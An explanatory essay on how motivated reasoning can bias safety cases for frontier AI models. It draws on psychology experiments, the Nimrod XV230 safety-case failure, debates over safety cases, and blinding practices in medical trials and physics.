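# Safeguards against motivated reasoning in scientific evidence and AI safety cases

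## Motivated reasoning and the safety case

Motivated reasoning is the habit of weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Psychologists have mostly studied it in people judging their own health, abilities or politics. It matters wherever people gather evidence about their own work, including in artificial intelligence, where the company that builds a model usually also tests it and then argues that it is safe enough to release. Engineers call such an argument a safety case when it is set out in steps with evidence for each.

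Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is the starting point for most later work on the subject. She defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguished two kinds. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while those with a directional goal want a particular answer. Either goal affects which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people bring to a problem, and people with a directional goal favour the ones most likely to produce the answer they want. Psychologists now mostly use the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which the directional goal dominates, according to a review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025).

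On Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they succeed. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university remembers her past successes more readily than her failures, and works out a theory of why her temperament suits study. Her memories may all be accurate, but she doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite, or that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted a different conclusion. Psychologists call this failure to notice one's own bias the illusion of objectivity.

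Motivated reasoning differs from fraud in that the person sincerely believes the claim, while a fraudster knows it is false. It differs from honest error in that it favors one direction. A mistyped figure is as likely to hurt its author's case as to help it, so such mistakes tend to cancel out over many results, while errors caused by motivated reasoning do not. Plain confirmation bias starts from a belief and does not require a wish. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes the usual criticism that people test the cases most likely to verify what they already think. A tester who expects a model to be dangerous and runs only the tests likely to show it fits that description, even without wanting that result.

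People tend to hear "biased" as an accusation of dishonesty. MacCoun (1998) remarks that the word usually comes with indignation, a sign that somebody has broken a norm. That norm is disinterestedness, one of four that the sociologist Robert Merton attributed to science, and it requires investigators to put their prejudices aside. Another of Merton's norms, organised scepticism, makes the scientific community responsible for examining new claims rigorously, whoever makes them, so a developer can accept this scrutiny without admitting any wrongdoing.

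### Unequal scrutiny

The main mechanism of motivated reasoning is that people accept welcome evidence quickly and re-examine unwelcome evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated this in a 1992 experiment, which the psychologist Dan Gilbert summarises in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez told volunteers that a saliva test would reveal a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each volunteer put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, but it was bad news only for those who believed green meant they did not have the deficiency.

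The volunteers who were hoping for green watched the strip much longer before they accepted the result. Ditto and Lopez also reported that people with the bad result were more likely to repeat the test, thought of more recent irregularities in their lives that might have affected it, and rated it as less accurate. In a companion experiment, volunteers judged a student's intelligence by uncovering items of information one at a time, most of them damning. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few items, while those who liked him kept going in search of something better.

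Nobody in these experiments misread a strip or a card. The bias lay in when they stopped looking.

Hutmacher and colleagues describe two views of what people do with the extra time they spend on unwelcome evidence. One is that they only think harder about it, and the other, held by Kunda, is that they also apply different rules to it. A well-known experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) suggests the second. They showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that executions deter crime and one finding that they do not. Each side criticized the methods of the study it disliked, citing problems such as small samples and missing controls. Kunda points out that these are respectable statistical objections, but that readers' use of them depended on the studies' conclusions. She also found limits to the effect. When she and B. R. Sherman gave people a study linking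 caffeine to a serious disease, readers threatened by the result rated its methods as less sound than others did, but they still distinguished its stronger features from its weaker ones.

Litigants are closer to the position of a developer, since they argue one side for money. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of volunteers the same file from a Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One volunteer in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for coming close, and the two then tried to settle while their legal costs mounted. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. Among pairs who learned their roles first, the plaintiffs' guesses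 exceeded the defendants' by $18,555 on average, and 28 per cent failed to settle. Among pairs who learned them after guessing, the average gap was $6,936, and 6 per cent failed to settle.

All of these people knew which side they were on when they bargained. Those in the second group had no side to favour while they read or guessed, so the smaller gap between their guesses reflects ordinary differences between readers. The experiment does not separate the effect of a role on reading from its effect on guessing, but it suggests that much of the bias arises while people are forming their view of the evidence, before a fair-minded review at the end could prevent it.

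### When harder scrutiny is rational

One serious objection to calling all this a bias is that surprising evidence deserves more checking, and unwelcome evidence is often surprising. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the odds one gave a claim beforehand by the strength of the new evidence. If a deficiency affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it errs one time in 100, the odds of having the deficiency start at 1 to 999. A bad result multiplies them by 99, which leaves a probability of about 9 per cent. The bad result is probably wrong, so the person should repeat the test, whereas repeating it after a good result would gain them almost nothing. This arithmetic alone could explain the behaviour of the volunteers with the paper strip.

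Hutmacher and colleagues describe the general argument. People usually have reasons for their convictions, so an argument against a conviction is more likely than average to be flawed, and it is sensible to look for the flaw. One reply is that this defence depends on the quality of the earlier evidence, and a person who chose sources they agreed with has no neutral baseline for their scepticism. Another is that, under a different standard of rationality, the soundness of a study's method does not depend on whether the reader likes its result. Hutmacher and colleagues leave open which standard to use, because they consider it a question of values that no experiment can settle.

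Several experiments show that wishes have an effect beyond what prior beliefs explain. Kunda gave readers an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. Men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the health risk as serious. The litigation experiment is stronger evidence because the volunteers had no prior stake in the case, both sides read identical files, and the bonus rewarded accuracy. Neither earlier beliefs nor posturing for negotiation explains the gap between the two sides' guesses very well.

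*The Fake News Effect* (2020) uses a neater design. Participants first give their median estimate of some factual quantity, the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message that the truth is higher or lower than their estimate, and judge whether its source is honest or lying. By the participant's own estimate, an honest source and a lying source each have a 50% chance of saying "higher". The message therefore carries no information about whether the source is honest, and a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule should not change their belief about it. On numerous topics, participants nonetheless gave more credit to messages that supported the answer they preferred.

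In a study that Hutmacher and colleagues discuss, Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked participants separately whether they believed a policy worked and whether they supported it. Some participants then rated a study's methods without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias, though the two may be hard to separate, since people may believe something because they want it to be true. The experiments also don't measure how large the effect is among professionals working on problems they know well. Nor can they show whether a particular engineer reran a failed test out of good judgment or hope, which the engineer may not know either.

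### Why resolving to be fair is a weak remedy

People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named the bias blind spot. Their participants rated themselves as less prone than other people to a list of common biases. Many still insisted that their self-assessments were accurate after reading how such a bias could have distorted them. This is probably because people check for bias by introspection, which reveals little motivated reasoning since they remember having had reasons for their conclusions.

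Intelligence does not seem to protect people much against motivated reasoning. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about risk, considers it fairly well established that good reasoners are no better than poor ones at judging their own vulnerability to bias, though it says so in a blog post, not a study. The legal scholar Dan Kahan writes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motives can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that researchers have found motivated reasoning among expert scientists. Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning skill reduces motivated reasoning or merely helps people produce better rationalisations, and the review by Hutmacher and colleagues includes studies on each side.

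Instructions to be careful have a mixed record. Kunda lists several experiments in which incentives or instructions to be accurate did not remove a bias, and explains that wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better method available and recognise it as better. One of these experiments, by Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), returned to the capital punishment studies. Telling readers to be objective and unbiased did not reduce their bias, but telling them to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite did.

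*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports a similar result among volunteers acting as litigants. Those who read about self-serving bias before negotiating expected it in their opponents but did not change their own predictions of what the judge would decide. When volunteers instead had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. In more recent work, accuracy incentives and feedback about bias have also reduced motivated reasoning somewhat, so resolving to be unbiased can help a little. But the large improvements came when experimenters changed what people did, or the order in which they did it.

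### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system safely enough in a particular setting. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case has four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments made up of claims that together imply the system meets those objectives, evidence for the claims, and a scope that states the conditions under which all this holds. A safety case must also explain why the evidence is sufficient, so test results or a checklist of good practices alone do not qualify.

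Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a current model, but don't claim that it would be good enough in practice. In this "inability argument", the model is safe because it could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. A smaller version covering only cyber-attacks, with invented test figures, might go like this.

1. *Scope.* The company will offer the model online to anyone with an account. Staff will review any activity that a monitoring system flags.
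2. *Objective.* The chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million a year.
3. *First claim.* The model could contribute to such an event only if it could carry out difficult parts of an attack. As evidence, the company cites security experts, who agree that a model below 65 on a set of 100 test tasks could not.
4. *Second claim.* The model will not gain more than 15 points over the next year from better prompting and added tools. The evidence is a forecast from earlier models. Today's score must therefore be below 50.
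5. *Third claim.* The model scores 45. The evidence is the company's test report.
6. *Conclusion.* The model cannot do what the harm would require, so for this use and this year it meets the objective.

The test in the fifth step is an evaluation, meaning any test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Its score depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it better instructions or more attempts. The experts' limit of 65 is a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the developer says it will act differently. Some developers also publish a risk report, an assessment of the risks from their models that often serves as a safety case.

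Every step is open to defeaters, specific doubts that would break it if they held, and a hopeful author can overlook them. The experts may have set the limit too high, or the earlier models may be a poor guide to this one. The fifth step is no safer, though it looks like plain measurement. Suppose the model can really solve 50 of the 100 tasks and the grading is wrong for one in ten of both its successes and its failures. Five real successes are recorded as failures and five real failures as successes, so the raw score is 50 and the case fails. Surprised, the team checks the 50 recorded successes and removes the five mistaken ones, but it doesn't check the 50 recorded failures because it has no particular reason to. The score drops to 45 and the case passes, even though everyone was honest, every correction was right, and the raw score of 50 was accurate.

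Elicitation raises the paper-strip problem again, since somebody has to decide when to stop. A team that gets a worrying score will look for a fault in the test, but it may not spend another month finding out whether better prompting would raise a reassuring one. The team can also decide after seeing results which tasks to count, how many attempts to allow and what to do about a run that crashed. Methodologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom.

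The form of a safety case adds to the difficulty. Kunda's motivated reasoner starts from a conclusion and assembles a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer. Someone writing a safety case is employed to do much the same. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance because a sound one is hard to write and hard to review. The example they cite most often is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost to a fire in 2006 after its safety case had missed the hazard. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the complaint, and report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective and that there is little empirical evidence either way. Their main argument for safety cases is that other people can challenge reasoning that is made explicit, but this requires that other people see the safety case.

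### Who writes it, and what they want

The developer writes the safety case before a decision such as whether to release a model. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, a reviewer inside or outside the company then examines it, and the decision-makers, perhaps the board or a regulator, read it last. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides. Another writer would be at a disadvantage, because the developer knows the system best and has the resources to study it.

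The developer also has the most to gain from concluding that the model is safe to release. It has already paid for the training and earns nothing from a finished model that it holds back. Competition makes delay more expensive and lets the company justify release by arguing that a less careful rival will get there first. Deadlines are a less obvious pressure. Testing tends to come late in the schedule, when a bad result means more work for tired people, and Hutmacher and colleagues list the wish to save effort as a motive alongside material gain.

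Belief in the mission can also motivate reasoning. Many people who work on AI safety inside these companies joined because they think their employer will handle a dangerous technology better than others would. For them, evidence that the company's model is unsafe also bears on whether they were right to join. The same review treats relevance to a person's identity as the most likely predictor of how strong their motivated reasoning will be, though the question needs more research. If that is right, sincere commitment to safety does not protect against motivated reasoning, and it may be harder to allow for than a financial interest, which a company can at least declare.

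These motives can bias different teams in different directions. A disaster could ruin the company, and its staff would live with the consequences like everyone else, which gives them a reason to take risks seriously. A safety researcher may even hope for an alarming result because it would make a more striking paper. But the people responsible for the release date have the clearest reasons to want reassurance.

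The timing of an outside review may matter a good deal. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to have to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully and showed less bias. Telling people this after they had seen the evidence had no effect, even if they had not yet given a judgement. The experiments used laboratory tasks and looked at general biases, so the finding may well not carry over to a company's test team. If it does, a reviewer whom the team expects from the start can change how it reads its own results, while one who arrives after the safety case is finished can only look for what the team missed.

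## How safety cases failed in older industries

Industries adopted safety cases in response to disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces them to the fire in the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough factory in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 people. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and regulations for offshore oil and gas followed in 1992. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator explains how its plant meets it. Having to explain why the plant is safe is meant to make operators more likely to notice safety problems.

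In September 2002, new regulations extended the safety case requirement to British military aircraft, including the Nimrod. The Nimrod's safety case became the standard example of how the method can fail.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire during a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Eleven minutes after the aircraft took on fuel from a tanker, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, declared a mayday and turned towards Kandahar. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts their last radio contact five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, a Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the aircraft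 had exploded.

The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank. Designers had created the danger in three steps, by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding an air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979, and installing permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no automatic fire-extinguishing system.

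Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best chance to find these flaws. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, took no part. Very few of them knew the safety case existed, Haddon-Cave (2017) told an audience of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

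BAE Systems listed the aircraft's hazards but did not finish assessing them. It left 40 per cent "Open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30 per cent "Unclassified", meaning nobody had rated them. Many carried only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the duct, was both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were unresolved.

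The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. It then rated the outstanding hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable", officially accepting a hazard that nobody had properly assessed. Haddon-Cave called the grounds for this manifestly inadequate. The team's leader later said, according to Army Technology, that the analysis had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

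He traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real evidence, but much of it came from different conditions. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old, the RAF had flown the fleet much harder since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were ageing. The record also included warnings, such as fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that caused little alarm. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. People who already believed that the aircraft was safe had little reason to look again, much like the volunteers in Ditto and Lopez's experiment who got good news from a test strip.

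QinetiQ was supposed to be a check on all this. According to Haddon-Cave, it never clarified its role as independent adviser. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry had also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ was independent in that it was a separate company, but nobody had made it responsible for finding faults or checked whether it had read the work before accepting its signature.

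Motivated reasoning doesn't fully explain the failure of the Nimrod safety case. If Haddon-Cave was right about the handover meetings, some people at BAE Systems knew that the work was incomplete, which is closer to deception. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledges failings in how the company applied its own procedures, accepts full responsibility for them and apologises. The ministry had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project while its logistics branch was trying to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years. One former senior officer told the review that by 2004 people who wanted to get ahead had to worry about their budgets rather than airworthiness, as they once had. Whatever the cause, the documents listed hazards that nobody had dealt with, and any careful reader could have found that list without knowing anyone's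 motives.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Haddon-Cave blamed how people had prepared the safety case. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and prominent critic of safety cases, partly blames the task itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, a criticism she had been making since at least 2011. She would instead ask them to show how the system could be unsafe.

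The Nimrod case suggests why the choice of question matters. An engineer asked how fuel could reach something hot enough to ignite it has to go and look at the compartment, while one asked whether the aircraft is safe could plausibly cite its 30 years of flying. Leveson's proposal also fits experiments in which people became less biased after imagining the opposite result or listing the weaknesses in their own case.

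She also worries that a safety case leads the regulator, who ought to be an adversary, into the same mindset as the people presenting the evidence. Andrew Rae summarised this worry in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. A reader of a safety case sees the hazards its author thought of, in the order the author chose. Writing a safety case also takes time. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

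Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked in the same discussion why confirmation bias, if it is such a big problem, does not affect the engineers who assess designs in civil aviation, which relies more on set standards. A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that presented the same evidence for the same equipment under both safety cases and set standards, and saw no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. These are only practitioners' impressions, and people do not always notice a bias they share with their colleagues. Still, these impressions count against the idea that safety cases are much worse than set standards.

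The alternative to a safety case is a set of prescriptive rules and an inspector who checks that the builder has followed each one. Rules leave less room for a persuasive author. But they can only cover hazards that their writers know about, and the writers often learn of hazards from accidents, so rules offer little protection when a system is new. Feakins and colleagues give flexibility as the reason for letting operators argue their own case.

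Civil aviation shows how much this gap can matter. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the design and its implementation met the safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when people set those requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor would make an automatic control system act wrongly. Rules can also contain wishful thinking. The contributor who saw no bias among assessors did see it in an international standard that lets companies claim old software as "proven in use" for a new purpose, under requirements the contributor considered weak. Relying on past use in this way is close to assuming that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

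Defenders of safety cases also say that the faults lie in how people use them. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them, involve front-line staff in writing them, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would think about managing risk and stop assuming safety. In his December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, although Feakins and colleagues say that the ministry has reviewed and rejected risk cases as a method. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the belief that companies produce safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Hobbs goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) and writes that researchers have shown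 it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Bad practice is common, which weakens the argument that practice is to blame rather than the method. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard many of the same complaints years before the Nimrod review. One witness, a former railway inspector, told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Hawkins, who defends the method, says that ineffective safety cases far outnumber good ones. The defenders are probably right that safety cases don't force their authors to be biased, but the basic format has no safeguard against bias, so someone has to deliberately add a search for faults.

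### Building in the search for faults

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, names confirmation bias as one of three common weaknesses in safety cases. Another is after-the-fact assurance, when a company finishes a system and only then argues that it is safe. By then the argument is too late to influence the design, and there is more pressure to conclude that the system is safe. The third is treating the safety case as paperwork, done to produce a document. These problems reinforce each other, since a team that only wants a document is likely to write it late, when it is also likely to want a favorable conclusion.

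His remedy is to change the order of the work, which he illustrates with an insulin infusion pump. The safety case's author starts with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and treats it as an open question. That claim depends on three smaller claims, that the makers have adequately addressed the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before breaking these down further, the author has to ask how each part of the argument might be wrong, now or in the future, then decide how to address each doubt and do so. The author repeats this at every level. Someone independent then reviews the safety case, and its owners keep it up to date for as long as the pump is in use.

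Hawkins also separates arguments that a hazard is under control from arguments that the evidence is trustworthy, such as claims about staff competence. Authors who mix the two tend to write long, rambling documents in which the main hazards are hard to find.

This method makes Leveson's question part of the safety case. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of the format, has a similar aim. The pump example is only an illustration, so it can't show whether authors who want approval would look for doubts as hard as an outsider would.

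### What AI developers left out

Feakins and colleagues, also at York, argue that safety cases for advanced AI share the name and basic idea of those in older industries but leave out much of the method. Researchers such as Buhl and colleagues justify using safety cases partly by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails unless AI developers also use those industries' techniques.

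Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to decisions throughout its development that made a crash less likely, as well as to tests in which it didn't crash. AI safety cases often start from a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous, as the inability argument does. Their largest omission is what happens before and after those tests. A fuller safety case would begin before training and continue until the developer retired the model. It might record, for instance, how the developer had changed the training to limit what the model learned about weapons.

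Another omission is systematic hazard analysis. Safety engineers identify what could cause harm, estimate its likelihood and severity, reduce the risk where they can, and decide who will accept the remaining risk. They record each hazard in a hazard log. AI safety cases tend to focus on a few catastrophic possibilities, which leaves it unclear how to handle hazards that vary in scale. A badly specified goal might do slight harm in one setting and enormous harm in another. Feakins and colleagues ask whether such a goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who should decide. They also criticise one published example for offering evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyber-attacks without arguing that the evidence is sufficient.

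Some of the older methods will be hard to transfer. Bloomfield and Rushby make similar criticisms, but concede that the maker of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know where people will use it and doesn't understand in detail how it works. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods to be difficult to apply to AI. Developers could adopt some practices sooner, such as starting the safety case early and keeping a hazard log, because these depend less on knowing how a model works or where it will be used. But a log is not enough by itself. BAE Systems' list of the Nimrod's hazards included the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. Somebody also needs the power to stop a release while serious hazards in the log remain unresolved.

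### Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents

There is very little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities work or are worth the cost either. It is therefore hard to say that prescriptive rules are better, but AI developers also cannot cite older industries as proof that safety cases work.

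It is hard to tell whether safety cases prevent disasters, partly because disasters are rare. Suppose a fleet loses one aircraft every ten years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. The chance of a decade without a loss would be about 37 per cent without safety cases and 61 per cent with them, so a decade without a loss would be weak evidence that they had helped. An industry that introduces safety cases after a disaster also tends to change its equipment, training and inspections at about the same time, so even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to any one change.

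Opinions are easier to collect, but many practitioners who think well of safety cases write them for a living. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) noted that little was known even about what safety experts saw as the method's benefits and challenges.

Researchers have not done much better at testing proposed improvements, such as ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case's conclusion. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. Their inventors showed a mild form of confirmation bias, which their field exists partly to guard against. They usually offered an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, and seldom ran a controlled experiment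 or checked the technique against historical cases.

Critics of safety cases cite the Nimrod accident as evidence that a safety case can create false confidence, while defenders cite Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent one would have prevented the loss. He reached that conclusion after the fire, when everyone knew which hazard mattered, and one accident cannot show how often safety cases succeed. The accident is better evidence of how they fail, because the unresolved hazards were on record before the aircraft took off.

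### Warning signs

Haddon-Cave listed twelve common shortcomings of military safety cases and recommended a list of seven traps by Tim Kelly, another York researcher. Many of these, such as obscure language, are matters of judgement. The following signs come from both lists, from Hawkins and from the Nimrod itself, and a reviewer can check for them by reading the documents or asking a simple question. Any of them can have an innocent explanation, and nobody seems to have tested how well they predict accidents.

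- Serious hazards are still open or unrated at sign-off, or carry only a note that they need further work.
- The rating of a hazard has improved between drafts, and nobody can point to new evidence or a design change that justifies it.
- The argument relies on a good safety record from an earlier version of the system, or from lighter use.
- The summary claims that the developer has dealt with every identified hazard, but the detailed log is less definite.
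- Work on the safety case began after the system was finished, and nobody can name anything that changed because of it.
- The people who operate the system had no part in writing the safety case.
- The independent reviewer cannot say which of the underlying reports they read or which claims they challenged.
- Nobody has revised the safety case since its approval, even after an incident involving one of its hazards.

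## Controlled comparison and blinding

These warning signs help a reviewer judge a finished safety case, after the evidence has been gathered. Researchers in medicine and physics protect evidence earlier, by withholding information that could lead the people who collect and judge it to favor the result they hope for.

### What each step removes

Suppose a surgeon tries a new dressing she has invented on 100 patients, and 70 of their wounds heal within a month. Many wounds heal under any dressing, so she needs a control group of similar patients who get the ordinary one. If 65 out of 100 controls heal, she can attribute only about five of the 70 recoveries to the new dressing.

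If a researcher testing a new wound dressing chooses which patients go into the control group, she may give the new dressing to robust patients and tell herself that she is being careful with the frail ones. Random assignment removes this choice. A computer decides who gets which dressing, so the groups differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

The surgeon still knows who got her dressing. She may visit those patients more often, and they may take better care of a wound they expect to heal. She may also count an almost closed wound as healed if it is under her dressing and as unhealed if it isn't. Blinding keeps people from knowing which condition or result they are judging. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) explain in *The impact of blinding on trial results* that blinding patients and carers reduces differences in care, while blinding the assessors who record the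 results reduces differences in judgement. Blinding can take some ingenuity. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes trials of a palate implant in which the manufacturer loaded some insertion devices and left others empty, so that even the surgeon did not know who had received an implant.

Even if the assessor is blinded, the surgeon can still fool herself. She can compare her dressing with a poor alternative, measure healing in whichever week makes the dressing look best, or forget about a trial that disappointed her.

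### How much unblinded assessors exaggerate

The best way to measure the effect of blinding assessors is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials that did this and had usable results, with 4,391 patients in total. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as whether a wound or fracture had healed.

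The odds ratio for each trial was the odds of failure among treated patients divided by the odds among controls. Dividing the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' gave an average of 0.64 across the trials, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.43 to 0.96. So if blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of failure by 20 per cent, unblinded assessors would typically report a cut of about 49 per cent.

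The unblinded assessors were more lenient than the blinded ones, especially with treated patients. They recorded 35 per cent fewer failures in the treated groups and 18 per cent fewer in the control groups. The two kinds of assessor disagreed about roughly a fifth of patients in a typical trial, but reclassifying a median of 3 per cent of patients would have removed the exaggeration of the treatment effect. An evaluator therefore can't rule out bias by showing that two graders usually agree.

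The same team later studied other kinds of outcome, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* lists their results. Unblinded assessors exaggerated outcomes measured on a scale by 0.23 standard deviations, and the ratio for outcomes measured as the time until an event was 0.73.

A larger study found no effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials on the same medical question. Across 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). The paper concluded that blinding might matter less than people believe, or that the study's method might have missed the effect, and it advised researchers to keep blinding in the meantime.

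Separate trials differ in many ways besides blinding, so comparisons within a single trial are probably more trustworthy. But trials with both kinds of assessor are unusual, and most of those that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found tested surgery or another procedure. When Pitre and colleagues pooled three studies of such trials, they got a ratio of 0.86, a much smaller exaggeration. The effect also varies a great deal, and in six of Hróbjartsson and colleagues' 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. A developer can't know in advance whether seeing a model's name will bias its grader, and hiding the name is far easier than blinding a surgeon.

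### Hiding the answer from the analysts

Physicists often know what answer to expect, so they are prone to the same unequal scrutiny as Ditto and Lopez's volunteers. Blind analysis hides the result until the analysts have settled their method.

One technique is a hidden offset. Suppose earlier experiments put some quantity at 10.0. A colleague sets the software to add a secret number, say 3.7, to every result. The analysts see 13.9 and can't tell whether they have confirmed the accepted value or contradicted it, so they have no reason to look harder for errors in one direction than in the other. Once they have finalized the method, the colleague reveals the number and they report 10.2. Another technique is to seal the part of the data where a discovery would appear. The analysts develop their method on simulations or on the remaining data, then run it on the sealed part.

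Either technique would have helped the team in the earlier cyber-attack example, who rechecked only their model's passes. If someone else had withheld the total from the team until they had checked a sample of both passes and failures, the corrections would have tended to cancel out.

Physicists have also tested a whole organisation by keeping a secret from most of its members. LIGO, which runs two gravitational-wave detectors in the United States, and its Italian partner Virgo let a few members secretly add fake signals to their data. Those members recorded what they had added, if anything, in a sealed envelope.

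On 16 September 2010 the detectors picked up a strong signal of the kind two merging stars or black holes would produce. The scientists alerted telescopes, calculated that random noise would imitate the signal about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. An independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope with about 400 people watching and learned that the signal was fake.

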